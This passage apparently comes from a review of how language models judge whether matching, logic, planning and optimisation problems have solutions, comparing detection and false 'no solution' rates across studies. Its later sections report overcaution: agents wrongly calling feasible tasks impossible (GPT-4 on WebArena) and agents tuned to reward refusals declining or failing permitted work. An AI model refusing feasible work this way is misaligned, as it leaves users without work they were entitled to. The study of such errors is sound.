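Hosseini and colleagues call the menu task strictly easier than constructing a solution because it only requires checking. For super stability, the number of steps doesn't support this. With 30 agents on each side, each candidate has 870 pairs that might block, so fully checking five candidates covers 4,350 pairs, while Irving's algorithm can delete at most 900. However, checking can stop at the first blocking pair, and a mistake in one check doesn't affect the next, whereas a wrong deletion can make every later step wrong.

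A correct "none of the above" is also a weaker claim than "no solution exists", because it covers only the four or five candidates on the menu rather than every possible matching. In this experiment the two claims were always both true or both false, since every menu for a feasible problem included a valid solution. Leaving the valid solution off some of those menus would show whether models understand the difference. A model that answered "none of the above" would then be right, but it would be making a false infeasibility claim if it added that no solution exists.

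### Picking the next weaker property

Almost all the wrong picks satisfied a weaker version of the requested property. Models chose a weakly stable matching when asked for a strongly stable one, a strongly stable matching when asked for a super stable one, and a weak-core allocation when asked for the strict core.

In the earlier two-by-two market, both A-agents prefer B1 and the B-agents are indifferent, so no strongly stable matching exists. Suppose a multiple-choice question offers A1–B1, A2–B2 as a candidate for strong stability. A model that looks only for two agents who would both strictly gain by pairing up finds none and approves the matching. It has checked weak stability correctly but overlooked A2 and B1, who violate strong stability because A2 would gain and B1 would be no worse off. The correct choice is "none of the above".

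The strict core takes longer to check, because groups of any size can block an allocation. A checker can draw an arrow from each owner to every owner whose house they like at least as much as the one they received. If the arrows form a loop and at least one of them is a strict improvement, the owners on that loop can trade and block the allocation. In the earlier example, suppose Ann and Ben trade houses and Carl keeps his own. Carl strictly prefers Ben's house to his own, and Ben likes Carl's house as much as Ann's, which he received. The arrows between Carl and Ben form a loop, so the allocation is not in the strict core. A checker that draws arrows only for strict improvements omits the one from Ben to Carl, finds no loop, and approves an allocation that is only in the weak core.

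These near misses partly reflect the test's design. The menus always included candidates with other recognised properties, and the infeasible instances for super stability all had a strongly stable matching. When GPT-5.2 had to construct its own answers, its errors were usually cruder, and most of its wrong matchings in large feasible markets were not even weakly stable. The menu results therefore show which wrong answers models accept, but they don't reliably predict which ones models produce.

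### When the stated aim and the choice differ

A model may also say it is looking for one property and then choose a solution with another. To measure this, Hosseini and colleagues showed models a menu of solutions without naming a target and asked which they preferred. Gemini 2.5 Flash then read each reply and identified the property the model gave as its main reason. The researchers compared that property with their own label for the chosen solution.

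The two often differed, especially when preferences contained ties or left some options unranked. With ties, models often failed to distinguish weaker from stronger versions of the same property. Their reasoning suggests this was because they mainly checked whether any two agents would both strictly gain, then compared the matchings that passed on other grounds, such as how highly people ranked their partners. An answer of "stable" can therefore be correct in the weak sense but misread by someone who needs strong or super stability.

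One author also labelled 36 of the replies and agreed with Gemini 2.5 Flash at a Cohen's kappa of 0.86. On this scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two other judge models agreed with the author less, at 0.72 and 0.76, mostly because of disagreements on housing problems with unranked options. The size of the gap is uncertain for those problems.

The scoring rule may also overstate the gap. It requires the stated property and the candidate's label to be the same, so a model that aims for weak stability and picks the strongly stable matching would count as inconsistent, even though a strongly stable matching is also weakly stable. Picking a weakly stable matching is not an error when the prompt asks only for a preference. It becomes a false stability claim only if the model says the matching meets a stricter requirement.

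### Repairs that make a matching worse

A nearly stable matching should be easy to repair once the blocking pair is found. Hosseini and colleagues gave the models from the 2025 study matchings with exactly one blocking pair, told them the matchings were unstable, and asked for the stable matching that is best for the proposing side. The researchers had made each unstable matching by swapping two agents' partners in that stable matching, so the models only had to swap them back.

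The table shows the average percentage of agents in blocking pairs before and after the repair. It covers the three strongest models and counts only complete, valid matchings.

| Agents per side | Before | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 5 | 3.9 | 10.7 | 2.2 |
| 50 | 2 | 43.8 | 14.8 | 21.0 |

The models' repairs almost always worked in the small markets. In markets with fifty agents on each side, the models received a matching in which 2 of the 100 agents were in a blocking pair and returned one in which 15 to 44 were. Each unstable answer was also a false claim that the matching was stable.

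A nearly correct starting point seems to have hurt the models in some large markets. With master lists and fifty agents a side, DeepSeek-R1 found the stable matching in 54% of markets when it started from scratch, but in only 28% when it started from a matching one swap away from the stable one. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share fell from 40% to 16%. Each percentage is based on 50 markets, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value between 0.01 and 0.02 for each drop. One possible reason is that a master list allows a very short solution from scratch. The agents choose in the order of the list, each taking the best partner still available, and no one has to undo a match. Asking a model to modify a matching may lead it to repair pairs one by one instead.

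Even with strict preferences, such repairs can cycle, as they did in the earlier three-by-three market. Hosseini and colleagues note that repairs made in random order eventually reach a stable matching with probability one. But this may take many steps in a large market, and a model that misreads one preference along the way can create a new blocking pair.

#### Telling the model which pairs block

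In the 2026 study, Hosseini and colleagues used a program, rather than the model, to find the flaws in wrong answers. They tested gpt-oss-120b on small markets and GPT-5.2 on large ones, with 30 feasible and 30 infeasible instances each for the strict core and for super stability. After a wrong answer, the program listed up to five blocking pairs or up to three blocking groups, and the model could try again twice.

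The feedback helped substantially with the strict core but hardly at all with super stability. The researchers attribute the difference to the models' first answers. In the housing markets, the models usually returned an allocation, so the program could point out what was wrong with it. In the matching markets, they mostly returned an empty answer, which has no blocking pairs to list.

After a wrong empty answer, the program did give the models some help by telling them that a valid solution existed, but they still seldom found one. Knowing that a solution exists does not show a model how to find it. GPT-5.2's difficulty is unsurprising, since it had rarely found a super stable matching in large markets before.

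Newer models may improve further with more rounds of feedback. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 100 attempts to find a stable assignment of workers to tasks. The agents had to learn the preferences from the feedback on each attempt. Among models released between May 2024 and November 2025, the newer ones generally scored higher, and the better ones tended to reason about longer preference lists. Agents were scored on reaching a good assignment, so a high score does not establish that they could judge an assignment's stability without feedback.

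## Do models lean the same way in logic, planning and optimisation problems?

Models do not lean the same way across these problems. On planning tasks, they rarely call a solvable problem unsolvable, and they fail to recognise most of the unsolvable ones. On logic formulas, older models without reasoning training call nearly everything solvable, while OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, leans towards calling them unsolvable. Several benchmarks in optimisation and mathematics cannot show which way a model leans, because they contain only solvable problems or do not count how often models reject sound ones.

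### Logic formulas

Boolean satisfiability asks whether a set of variables can take the values true and false so that every condition on a list holds. Each condition, called a clause, joins variables or their negations with "or". Here is a formula with three clauses:

1. *x* or *y*
2. not *x*, or *y*
3. not *y*

Clause 2 requires *y* to be true if *x* is true, and clause 1 requires *y* to be true if *x* is false. Clause 3 requires *y* to be false, so the formula is unsatisfiable (UNSAT). Changing clause 3 from "not *y*" to "*y*" makes the formula satisfiable (SAT), because setting *y* to true then satisfies all three clauses. A model that answers "UNSAT" to the changed formula makes a false infeasibility claim.

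As with matchings, one valid solution proves that a formula is satisfiable, while a proof that none exists has to cover every case.

*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) tested 12 models on random 3-SAT formulas, which have three variables in each clause. A conventional solver determined whether each formula was satisfiable. The prompt asked for the answer "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", so both answers had an agreed format.

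Random formulas give a strong hint about their own answer. Each clause rules out one assignment in eight, so a formula with *N* variables and *L* clauses has on average

2ᴺ × (7/8)ᴸ

satisfying assignments. With 75 variables and 3.5 clauses per variable, that is more than 20 million. With 5.5 clauses per variable, it is less than 0.05. In practice, large random formulas switch from almost always satisfiable to almost always unsatisfiable at about 4.26 clauses per variable. A program that only counted clauses could therefore score well without solving anything.

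Most of the models did not even adjust to the count. They kept answering "satisfiable" at ratios where hardly any formulas are satisfiable, so their scores were nearly perfect at low ratios and near zero at high ones. The exceptions were GPT-5, o1, DeepSeek's reasoning model and, oddly, the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

#### Pairs that differ by one edit

To remove the hint given by the ratio of clauses to variables, Zhang and colleagues collected unsatisfiable formulas with ratios of only 3.5 to 4.0. Most formulas in this range are satisfiable, so a model that guesses from the ratio gets these wrong. Detection rates fell as the formulas grew, sharply from 25 variables upwards. Models without reasoning training, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, missed almost all the larger formulas. The reasoning models' detection rates also fell, but from a higher level.

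The researchers then paired each unsatisfiable formula with a satisfiable variant. To make the variant, they tried negating one variable in one clause, then replacing one variable with another, then deleting a clause, and stopped when the solver found a satisfying assignment. There were 70 pairs at each size. The two formulas in a pair have almost the same ratio, so a model that relies on the ratio gives both the same answer and gets exactly one right.

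Their measure is the share of pairs on which a model gets both formulas right. If every reply is one of the two verdicts, it has a simple link to discrimination:

discrimination = share of pairs with both right − share with both wrong.

Guessing by coin toss would get both twins right on 25% of pairs and both wrong on another 25%. At 25 variables, the models without reasoning training typically got both right on fewer than 20% of pairs, while their overall accuracy stayed around 50%. Their discrimination was therefore about zero, and they gave the same answer to both twins more often than coin tosses would.

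Zhang and colleagues plot results by verdict but do not state how often models called a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. With 25 variables, GPT-5 got both formulas right in 79% of pairs, so it failed to recognise at most 21% of the satisfiable ones, and its discrimination was at least 58 points. With 50 variables, it got both right in 35% of pairs, but only about a fifth of the runs finished.

A smaller test with graph colouring allows a closer estimate. On edited pairs of graphs at size *N* = 30, GPT-5 had a precision of 0.78 (the share of its positive verdicts that were right) and a recall of 0.76 (the share of positive cases it found). Since half the graphs were colourable, these figures imply that it wrongly called 21% to 24% of the colourable graphs uncolourable. This is a range because the paper does not say which verdict counts as positive. GPT-5 misjudged a similar share of the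 uncolourable graphs, so its errors leaned neither way. In Heyman and Zylberberg's earlier colouring tests, however, most errors were false claims of impossibility.

The evidence on o1 is less consistent. Zhang and colleagues report that it answered "unsatisfiable" more often than the other strong models. Every formula in the test with 3.5 clauses per variable was satisfiable, so each such answer at that ratio was false. But their text names o1 as the exception to the high accuracy at that ratio, and names GPT-5, DeepSeek's reasoning model and GPT-3.5 Turbo as the exceptions on recall. Accuracy and recall are the same number when all the formulas are satisfiable, so the two lists cannot both be right.

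#### The same problem in another form

Zhang and colleagues also rewrote the 3-SAT pairs as a network problem, vertex cover, which asks whether a limited number of points can touch every link in the network. The rewriting preserves the answer. On formulas with 25 variables, GPT-5's pair score dropped from 79% to about 27%, close to what random guessing would score.

Across all the models, verdicts on the formula matched those on its network version 75% of the time, and those on a third version, about packing objects into a space, 80% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that models follow stable decision rules. The agreement is weak evidence of skill, though, because a model that always said "yes" would have verdicts that matched 100% of the time.

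Models can also lean towards "satisfiable" when the problem is tractable. Like stable matching, satisfiability with only two variables per clause has a fast algorithm. GPT-5 did well on such formulas with up to 50 variables, but Claude Opus 4 recognised almost none of the larger unsatisfiable ones.

### Looking for a solution when the task needs a proof

Models can lean differently on the same formulas. In *The Tell-Tale Trace*, Sourav and Balwani (2026) tested five open models of modest size. At the difficulty levels they chose for it, Llama3-70B answered 52.6% of satisfiable formulas correctly but only 15.9% of unsatisfiable ones. It falsely claimed that the formula was satisfiable in 80.0% of its replies to the unsatisfiable formulas. The two Qwen3 models got nearly all the unsatisfiable formulas right.

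Llama's 52.6% score on satisfiable formulas counts only replies that included an assignment the solver could verify. The other 47.4% may include wrong assignments and unfinished replies as well as false claims of "UNSAT", so the score doesn't give Llama's false-claim rate. Qwen3-14B solved more than 90% of the satisfiable formulas at every level, so its false-claim rate was below 10%, and it did not get the unsatisfiable formulas right just by answering "UNSAT" to everything.

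Sourav and Balwani sorted the sentences in the models' written reasoning by function. In replies that wrongly ended in "satisfiable", the models checked candidate assignments more and searched for contradictions less than in correct replies. A model that works this way is looking for a solution when it needs to prove that none exists.

The researchers took 52 unsatisfiable formulas that Llama3-70B had called satisfiable, and told the model to split the problem into cases, follow the consequences and look for contradictions. This corrected 44 of the 52 answers, compared with 6 when they only asked it to try again. But the longer prompt also included a warning that the formula might be unsatisfiable, and the researchers did not test it on satisfiable formulas. The gain may therefore partly reflect a greater readiness to answer "UNSAT".

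### Planning

A planning task describes a starting state, a goal and a set of actions, each of which is possible only under certain conditions. A solution is a sequence of possible actions that reaches the goal. In Blocksworld, the oldest standard example, a robot hand moves one block at a time to build specified stacks.

Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, gave o1-preview, the first public version of o1, 600 solvable Blocksworld problems and 100 unsolvable ones. They made each unsolvable problem by adding one "*x* is on *y*" requirement to the goal. For instance, if A must be on B and B on C, adding "C is on A" makes the goal impossible because blocks can't be stacked in a loop. They also tested a version that replaced the names of objects and actions with random strings, which leaves the logic unchanged.

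| o1-preview's replies | Blocksworld (%) | With random names (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Unsolvable problems** | | |
| Said that no plan exists | 27 | 16 |
| Returned an empty plan without explanation | 19 | 5 |
| Returned a full plan | 54 | 79 |
| **Solvable problems** | | |
| Said that no plan exists | 0 | 11.5 |

Earlier models generally produced a plan for every problem, so their rates were zero on both kinds. With ordinary names, o1-preview made no false infeasibility claims and its discrimination was 27 points. With random names, its discrimination was 4.5 points (range −2 to 13 by Newcombe's method), so its infeasibility claims carried little or no information about whether a plan existed.

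The random names also made the solvable problems much harder. In the main tests, o1-preview solved 98% of the ordinary problems and 37% of the renamed ones. False claims of infeasibility appeared with this added difficulty, as they did for GPT-5.2 with larger matching markets.

The prompt's wording probably lowered the detection rates. A prompt for unsolvable Blocksworld problems in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) asks o1-preview for a plan and tells it to provide nothing else. A model that follows this instruction has no clear way to report that no plan exists. Some of the empty plans may have been attempts to do so. Under the convention in the matching experiment, all of them would count as reports that no plan exists, which would raise the detection rate on ordinary Blocksworld from 27% to 46%. The false-claim rate might rise too, but the researchers do not report how many empty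 plans the model gave on solvable problems.

#### An explicit way to say "unsolvable"

A newer experiment gave models that option, and they still rarely detected unsolvable tasks. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) tested four models on 50 tasks written in ordinary language, 10 of them unsolvable. The models made 1,800 attempts in total, using six prompting strategies and three agent designs. A hidden formal model of each task determined whether every action was possible and whether a plan existed.

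Models using the prompting strategies had to return either a complete plan or the flag "unsolvable". The agents acted step by step in a simulator and could end an attempt by declaring the goal unachievable. In total, the systems correctly declared the task unsolvable in 32 of the 360 attempts at unsolvable tasks (9%) and wrongly did so in 1 of the 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks (0.07%).

These systems often failed on solvable tasks. The best combination solved 78% of them when it planned in advance, and no more than 40% when it acted step by step. Almost all the failures came from proposing or taking an impossible action, missing the goal or running out of steps, rather than from falsely claiming that no solution existed. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't make models say "none exists", even when the instructions allow it.

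The low detection rate is based on only ten unsolvable tasks, which the systems attempted 36 times each, so one or two easily recognised tasks could account for most of the 32 successful detections. The simulator also ended an attempt as soon as an agent tried an impossible action, so some agents may have lost the chance to notice that the goal was unreachable.

Models that plan better may behave differently. The models in this experiment included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is small and dated. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, 2025) reports that GPT-5 performed about as well as conventional planning programs on newly created tasks, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro remained competitive with the best of those programs when the names in the tasks were meaningless. Those results count solved tasks, so they don't show whether the same models would recognise an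 unsolvable one.

How well models recognise an unsolvable task also depends on why it is unsolvable. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) found that models handled contradictions stated in their instructions far better than missing information, which they tended to invent. When the researchers removed a required tool, open models often went ahead anyway, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did poorly. A model can find a stated contradiction by comparing two sentences, but to notice a missing tool it has to work out what the plan would need.

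### Puzzles with a lopsided score

In some puzzles, models do much better on the unsolvable instances than on the solvable ones. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) tested models on 8-puzzles and Zebra puzzles. In an 8-puzzle, the player puts eight numbered tiles in order on a three-by-three board by sliding them into the one empty square. A Zebra puzzle gives clues about a row of houses, such as who lives next to whom, and asks for an arrangement that fits them all. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

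| Model | 8-puzzle, solvable | 8-puzzle, unsolvable | Zebra, solvable | Zebra, unsolvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | 40.2 | 79.0 | 94.5 | 91.0 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 43.6 | 97.0 | 65.0 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.1, low effort | 28.9 | 98.0 | 48.0 | 91.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.6 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 69.0 |

GPT-5.1's 8-puzzle scores suggest, but don't establish, a strong lean towards "unsolvable". The 71% of solvable puzzles that it got wrong may include both false claims that no solution exists and faulty solutions. The scores don't separate the two, so its discrimination could be anywhere from 27 to 98 points.

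The 8-puzzle also has a shortcut that could let a model detect most unsolvable boards without leaning towards either answer. It uses the number of pairs of tiles that are in the wrong order when the board is read row by row, ignoring the gap. A sideways move leaves this count unchanged. A move up or down carries one tile past two others, which changes the count by two or leaves it the same. The solved board has a count of zero, so a board with an odd count cannot be solved. A model can use this rule to identify an unsolvable board in a few lines, while a solution can take up to 31 moves.

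However, models can miss impossibility even when the proof is short. The goals in the unsolvable Blocksworld problems also contain contradictions that a reader could spot quickly, but o1-preview explicitly reported only 27% of the problems as unsolvable.

Qwen3-4B's results are the clearest sign that a model's lean depends on the task. It recognised none of the unsolvable 8-puzzles but 69% of the unsolvable zebra puzzles, and it solved only 2% of the solvable zebra puzzles. A single figure for how readily it says "unsolvable" would therefore be misleading.

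### Optimisation tests that contain only feasible problems

In optimisation, a solution has to satisfy every constraint and also do well on some measure such as cost. *ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 200 business problems of ten types, including delivery routes, staff shifts and warehouse placement. GPT-5.2-pro did best, meeting every constraint on 65.0% of the problems, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview did worst, at 44.5%.

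Most of the remaining replies presented an arrangement that broke at least one constraint. This resembles a false stability claim because the answer has the required form but not the required property. The rate depended heavily on the type of problem. The models met all the constraints on 85% of warehouse problems, but together they produced only one valid answer in 120 attempts at assigning crews to tasks.

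All 200 problems have a solution, so the benchmark cannot measure how often models detect unsolvable ones. It also cannot measure how often they falsely claim that no solution exists, because each model had to fill in a fixed form with its decisions, and the scoring has no category for that claim. Crew assignment would have been a good test of whether models make the claim when they cannot solve a problem.

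An AI agent drafted the problems, and a commercial solver, Gurobi, checked each draft. When a draft had no solution, Gurobi identified a small set of constraints that could not all hold, and the agent revised the problem. The researchers could easily have kept the infeasible drafts, but they used them only as steps towards feasible problems.

*SCHEDBench* (2026) is larger, but it also cannot test whether a model recognises an impossible problem, because all 1,132 of its scheduling problems have solutions. The problems come from established collections, which average from about 30 to 740 constraints per problem, and each is supplied with the value of its best-known solution. The benchmark can still detect invalid schedules and false claims that no solution exists.

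### Flawed problems in research mathematics

Research mathematics has the opposite gap. The available test measures how often models notice a flawed problem, but not how often they call a sound problem flawed. *Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes 99 new problems that mathematicians submitted and reviewers rejected as flawed. Some contain contradictions, some lack a necessary assumption, and others have no unique answer. Models get credit only for pointing out that the problem is faulty.

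Eleven models tried each problem three times. The open model GLM-5 had the highest average, 49.5%, followed by gpt-oss-120b at 43.8% and Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5, both at 43.1%. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 26.6%, and the largest Qwen3 model reached 2.7%.

The researchers' statement that no model exceeds 50% applies to this average. GLM-5 recognised 73.7% of the flawed problems in at least one of its three attempts, so it could find the fault in many problems but did not do so reliably.

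These scores only partly measure how well models detect infeasibility. They also cover problems with a missing assumption, where the right reply is closer to "I cannot tell", and problems without a unique answer, which have more than one solution. Son and colleagues do not report separate scores for problems that contradict themselves.

They also do not report how often models reject a sound problem. The benchmark includes 340 difficult problems that the researchers consider sound, but wrongly calling one of them flawed is scored the same as making an algebra mistake. GLM-5 solved 9.6% of these problems on average, compared with 26.4% for GPT-5. GLM-5's lead on the flawed problems could mean that it is better at finding faults, or that it more readily declares problems faulty when it cannot solve them.

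More reasoning helped gpt-oss-120b solve hard problems but didn't help it recognise flawed ones. At high effort it solved 26.5% of the hard problems at least once in three attempts, up from 18.5% at medium effort. It recognised 52.5% of the flawed problems at least once, down from 60.6%, though that drop is small enough to be due to chance.

A count of false rejections might also include a few correct ones, because Son and colleagues estimate that up to 5% of their problems contain a substantive error.

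### Which way each task leans

The table includes matching markets and engineering for comparison. Its last column shows whether the researchers tested both solvable and unsolvable problems, and whether they reported both error rates.

| Task | Models | Direction of error | Both kinds tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super stable matching, 30 agents a side | GPT-5.2, gpt-oss-120b | Says "none exists" too often | Yes |
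| Strict core, 30 owners | GPT-5.2 | Always offers an allocation | Yes |
| Random 3-SAT | Older models without reasoning training | Says "satisfiable" too often | Yes, but rates appear only in plots |
| Random 3-SAT | o1 | Leans towards "unsatisfiable" | Yes, but rates appear only in plots |
| Graph colouring | GPT-5 | Neither | Yes |
| Satisfiability, adjusted difficulty | Llama3-70B | Says "satisfiable" too often | Yes, but no false-claim rate |
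| 8-puzzle | GPT-5.1, low effort | Unclear | Yes, but no false-claim rate |
| Blocksworld, ordinary names | o1-preview | Offers a plan that cannot work | Yes |
| Planning in five domains | Four models, two families | Offers a plan or keeps acting | Yes |
| Beams past their limit | Opus 5, Opus 4.8 | Accepts an impossible design | Yes |
| Business optimisation | Six reasoning models | Offers an invalid answer | No, feasible only |
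| Flawed research mathematics | Eleven reasoning models | Answers a faulty problem | Yes, but no count of sound problems rejected |

Comparing two rows doesn't isolate the effect of the task, because the studies also used different models, prompts and scoring rules. Comparisons within a study are more useful. GPT-5.2 had the same permission to return an empty answer on super stability and the strict core but leaned in opposite directions, so the task affects the lean. Llama3-70B and the Qwen3 models behaved differently on unsatisfiable formulas under the same prompts, so the model matters too.

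None of the features considered so far predicts which way a model leans. False infeasibility claims rose with difficulty in Blocksworld and for GPT-5.2 in matching markets, but the planning agents failed most of their step-by-step tasks and almost never claimed that one was infeasible. A short proof of impossibility may help with the 8-puzzle, but it did little for o1-preview in Blocksworld. Part of the apparent difference between logic and planning in o1 and o1-preview may come from the form of the question. o1 gave many "unsatisfiable" verdicts on a 3-SAT prompt that offered two verdicts to choose from, while the Blocksworld prompt asked o1-preview only for a plan.

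## What is a model's "no solution" worth to the person who receives it?

A model's answer that no solution exists is weaker evidence the more often the model gives that answer when a solution does exist. An empty answer from GPT-5.2 is strong evidence that a market with ten agents on each side has no super stable matching, but almost no evidence when there are thirty agents on each side.

### How far the claim should move an opinion

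Suppose someone has 1,000 markets with ten agents on each side and expects 10% of them to have no super stable matching. At the rates that Hosseini and colleagues measured, GPT-5.2 would answer "none" on about 67 of the 100 infeasible markets and on at most 30 of the 900 feasible ones. An answer of "none" would therefore raise the probability that a market is infeasible from 10% to about 69%.

With thirty agents on each side, the model would answer "none" on about 97 of the 100 infeasible markets and on up to 840 of the 900 feasible ones. With 840 such errors, a "none" answer raises the probability that a market is infeasible from 10% to only 10.3%.

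Bayes' rule gives the general formula. If *p* is the probability of infeasibility before the claim (the prior), *H* the detection rate and *F* the false-claim rate, the probability after the claim is

*pH* / (*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

The table applies it to four cases from earlier sections. The last row covers the planning systems that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested.

| Who says "none exists" | *H* (%) | *F* (%) | *H*/*F* | From a 10% prior to | From a 50% prior to |
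|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, super stable, 10 a side | 67 | 3 | 20 | 69% | 95% |
| GPT-5.2, super stable, 30 a side | 97 | 93 | 1.04 | 10.3% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, super stable, 30 a side | 53 | 43 | 1.2 | 12% | 55% |
| Planning systems | 9 | 0.07 | 128 | 93% | 99% |

Claude and the planning systems have almost the same discrimination, 10 and 9 points, but a claim from the planning systems is much stronger evidence that a task is unsolvable, because their ratio *H*/*F* is much higher. They rarely called any task unsolvable, but it made sense to believe them when they did.

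The high ratios are uncertain because they depend on very few false claims. If the planning systems had made four false claims instead of one, their ratio would be 32, and a "no solution" claim would raise the probability that no solution exists from 10% to 78%. GPT-5.2 made at most one false claim in 30 small markets, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 17% by the Wilson interval. At that rate, a claim would raise the probability from 10% to only 31%.

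A reader can't tell from an empty answer which row of the table applies. GPT-5.2's explanations were more detailed for small markets, but nobody has tested whether readers could use the level of detail to tell true claims from false ones.

A claim can also be very likely true and still add no information. Someone who already knows how rare super stable matchings are in large random markets learns nothing from a program that always answers "none".

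### What each mistake costs

A wrong solution is easy to catch when a program can check it. The person then knows that the question is still open.

A false "none exists" gives the person nothing to check, and it suggests that further search is pointless.

A matching wrongly called stable is as easy to check as any other wrong matching, but people may not think to check an answer that looks finished. The error can then go unnoticed until someone finds the blocking pair. Under ordinary stability, the two agents in that pair have a reason to look for each other. When a model falsely claims that no stable matching exists, nobody knows which partner they could have had.

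To put numbers on this, suppose a hospital wants a super stable assignment of trainees to wards. Assume that:

- such an assignment is worth $20,000 more than the hospital's fallback;
- a specialist can settle for $2,000 whether one exists, and find it if it does;
- checking a proposed assignment costs almost nothing;
- the hospital starts out thinking that a solution is as likely as not.

If the model answers "none exists", hiring the specialist is worthwhile when the chance that a solution exists anyway is above 10%, because the specialist charges $2,000 and a missed solution costs $20,000. With ten trainees and ten wards, that chance is about 5%. Accepting the claim costs the hospital about $950 on average, which is less than the fee, so it should accept. With thirty of each, the chance is 49% and the average loss is about $9,800, so the hospital should hire the specialist.

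If the model had instead returned an unstable assignment, the check would have exposed it and the hospital would have hired the specialist anyway, so the mistake would have cost almost nothing. Accepting a false "none exists" costs $18,000, the value of the missed assignment minus the fee.

In real matching markets, the "specialist" is a short program, so nobody needs to rely on the model's answer. The example is more like problems that take a lot of work to solve or rule out, such as a large timetable or a complicated design.

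### "I cannot" and "it cannot be done"

A model may decline a task because of its own limits. *Recognizing Limits* (Zhang, Xu and Cai, 2025) calls requests beyond a language model's capabilities "infeasible". An earlier version of the paper, *Defining Boundaries* (Zhang, Xu and Cai, 2024), sorts these requests into four kinds, which require acting in the physical world, using online tools, handling anything other than text, or having self-awareness. A person can do some tasks that a text-only model cannot, such as dusting a bookshelf or booking a flight.

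A person who is told "I cannot" should give the task to someone else or give the model the tool it lacks, whereas a person who is told "it cannot be done" should change the requirements or give up. GPT-5.2 solved none of the large markets that had a super-stable solution. "I cannot" would have been the accurate reply there, and the user would have turned to a proper algorithm.

Older models could already tell quite well which requests were beyond them. When the researchers asked GPT-4 how confident it was that a request was feasible, it scored a randomly chosen feasible request higher than an infeasible one about 96.5% of the time. But a request to dust a shelf is visibly different from a request to summarise a text, while a feasible matching market and an infeasible one can look alike until someone works through the preferences.

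In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) removed essential tools from tasks and told agents to reply "STOP", with a brief note of what was missing, if they could not complete the task with the remaining tools. A user can check that note against the list of tools and supply the missing one, so a false "STOP" is easier to correct than an empty answer.

### Agents that declare feasible tasks infeasible

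In automated work, a person may never see a false claim that no solution exists, because the software that receives it can drop the task.

The highest measured rate of false "impossible" claims comes from *WebArena* (2023), a test of agents on realistic websites. GPT-4 called 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible, mainly because of a hint in the prompt that it could stop if a task seemed unachievable. If 10% of tasks were impossible, a task that GPT-4 called impossible would have had only a 17% chance of being so, even if GPT-4 had recognised every impossible task. Without the hint, its overall success rate rose to 14.41%, and it still recognised 44.44% of the impossible tasks.

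Newer agents do this much less often, at least on command-line tasks. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) ran two automated searches to improve the prompts and control code around GPT-5.5. One search rewarded only correct refusals of blocked tasks, and the other also rewarded solving feasible ones. They then ran each resulting agent three times on 45 feasible tasks. The agent from the first search wrongly declined about 6 of 135 attempts (4.4%), and the agent from the second declined about 1 (0.7%), a difference that could be chance.

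Rewarding refusals alone did more damage in a simulated retail service. On new tasks, the first version completed only 9 of 32 feasible requests, compared with 19 for the second, and it handled blocked requests no better than the starting version did. The reported figures show no false refusals, so the agent seems to have attempted the other 23 feasible requests and failed.

*AgentAbstain* suggests a higher rate for a wider range of work. It tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair has one task the model should carry out and a slightly altered version it should decline or query. About half the pairs ask only for information. On these, an agent fails the feasible version only if a judge model classifies its reply as declining or querying. The published averages imply that this happened in about 15% of cases. That figure includes clarifying questions and warnings, so the rate of outright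 claims that a task is impossible must be lower.

A model that can write and run code may still falsely claim that no solution exists. Hosseini and colleagues found that, for matching markets with fifty agents on each side, most of the models' programs ran out of time, and the few that finished wrongly reported that no solution existed.

#### What a constant "infeasible" would score

Some of these tests would reward an agent that declared every task infeasible. Cheng and colleagues report that the best single agent, GPT-5.5, wrongly carried on with 23.5% of the infeasible tasks. When they split the work between a model that planned and another that acted, the best pair carried on with 2.6%. An agent that always stopped would score a perfect 0%. The researchers ran the pairs only on infeasible tasks, so they didn't measure how often the pairs would wrongly stop on feasible ones.

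They also report a joint score that counts stopping on a feasible task as a failure, but always stopping still scores well when the feasible tasks are hard. Of the 272 tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, 107 were infeasible, so always stopping would score 39.3%. The best single agent scored 37.1%. For the pairs of models, the researchers took the feasible part of the joint score from single-agent runs, so we can't tell from it whether the pairs stopped too often.

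The original τ-bench can reward inaction too, because it mainly checks whether the customer database ends up in the right state. If a customer asks for a refund that the rules forbid, the database should stay unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail ones. A later audit, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), puts the retail figure at 5 tasks out of 115, or about 4%.

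Desktop agents show the same effect. In *WindowsWorld* (2026), the agent UIPath performed poorly on general tasks but scored high on infeasible ones because it often judged tasks incomplete. The best version of GPT-5.2 recognised only 25% of the infeasible tasks.

*AgentAbstain* prevents this with a paired score. An agent has to get both versions of a task right, so one that always refuses scores 0%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%.

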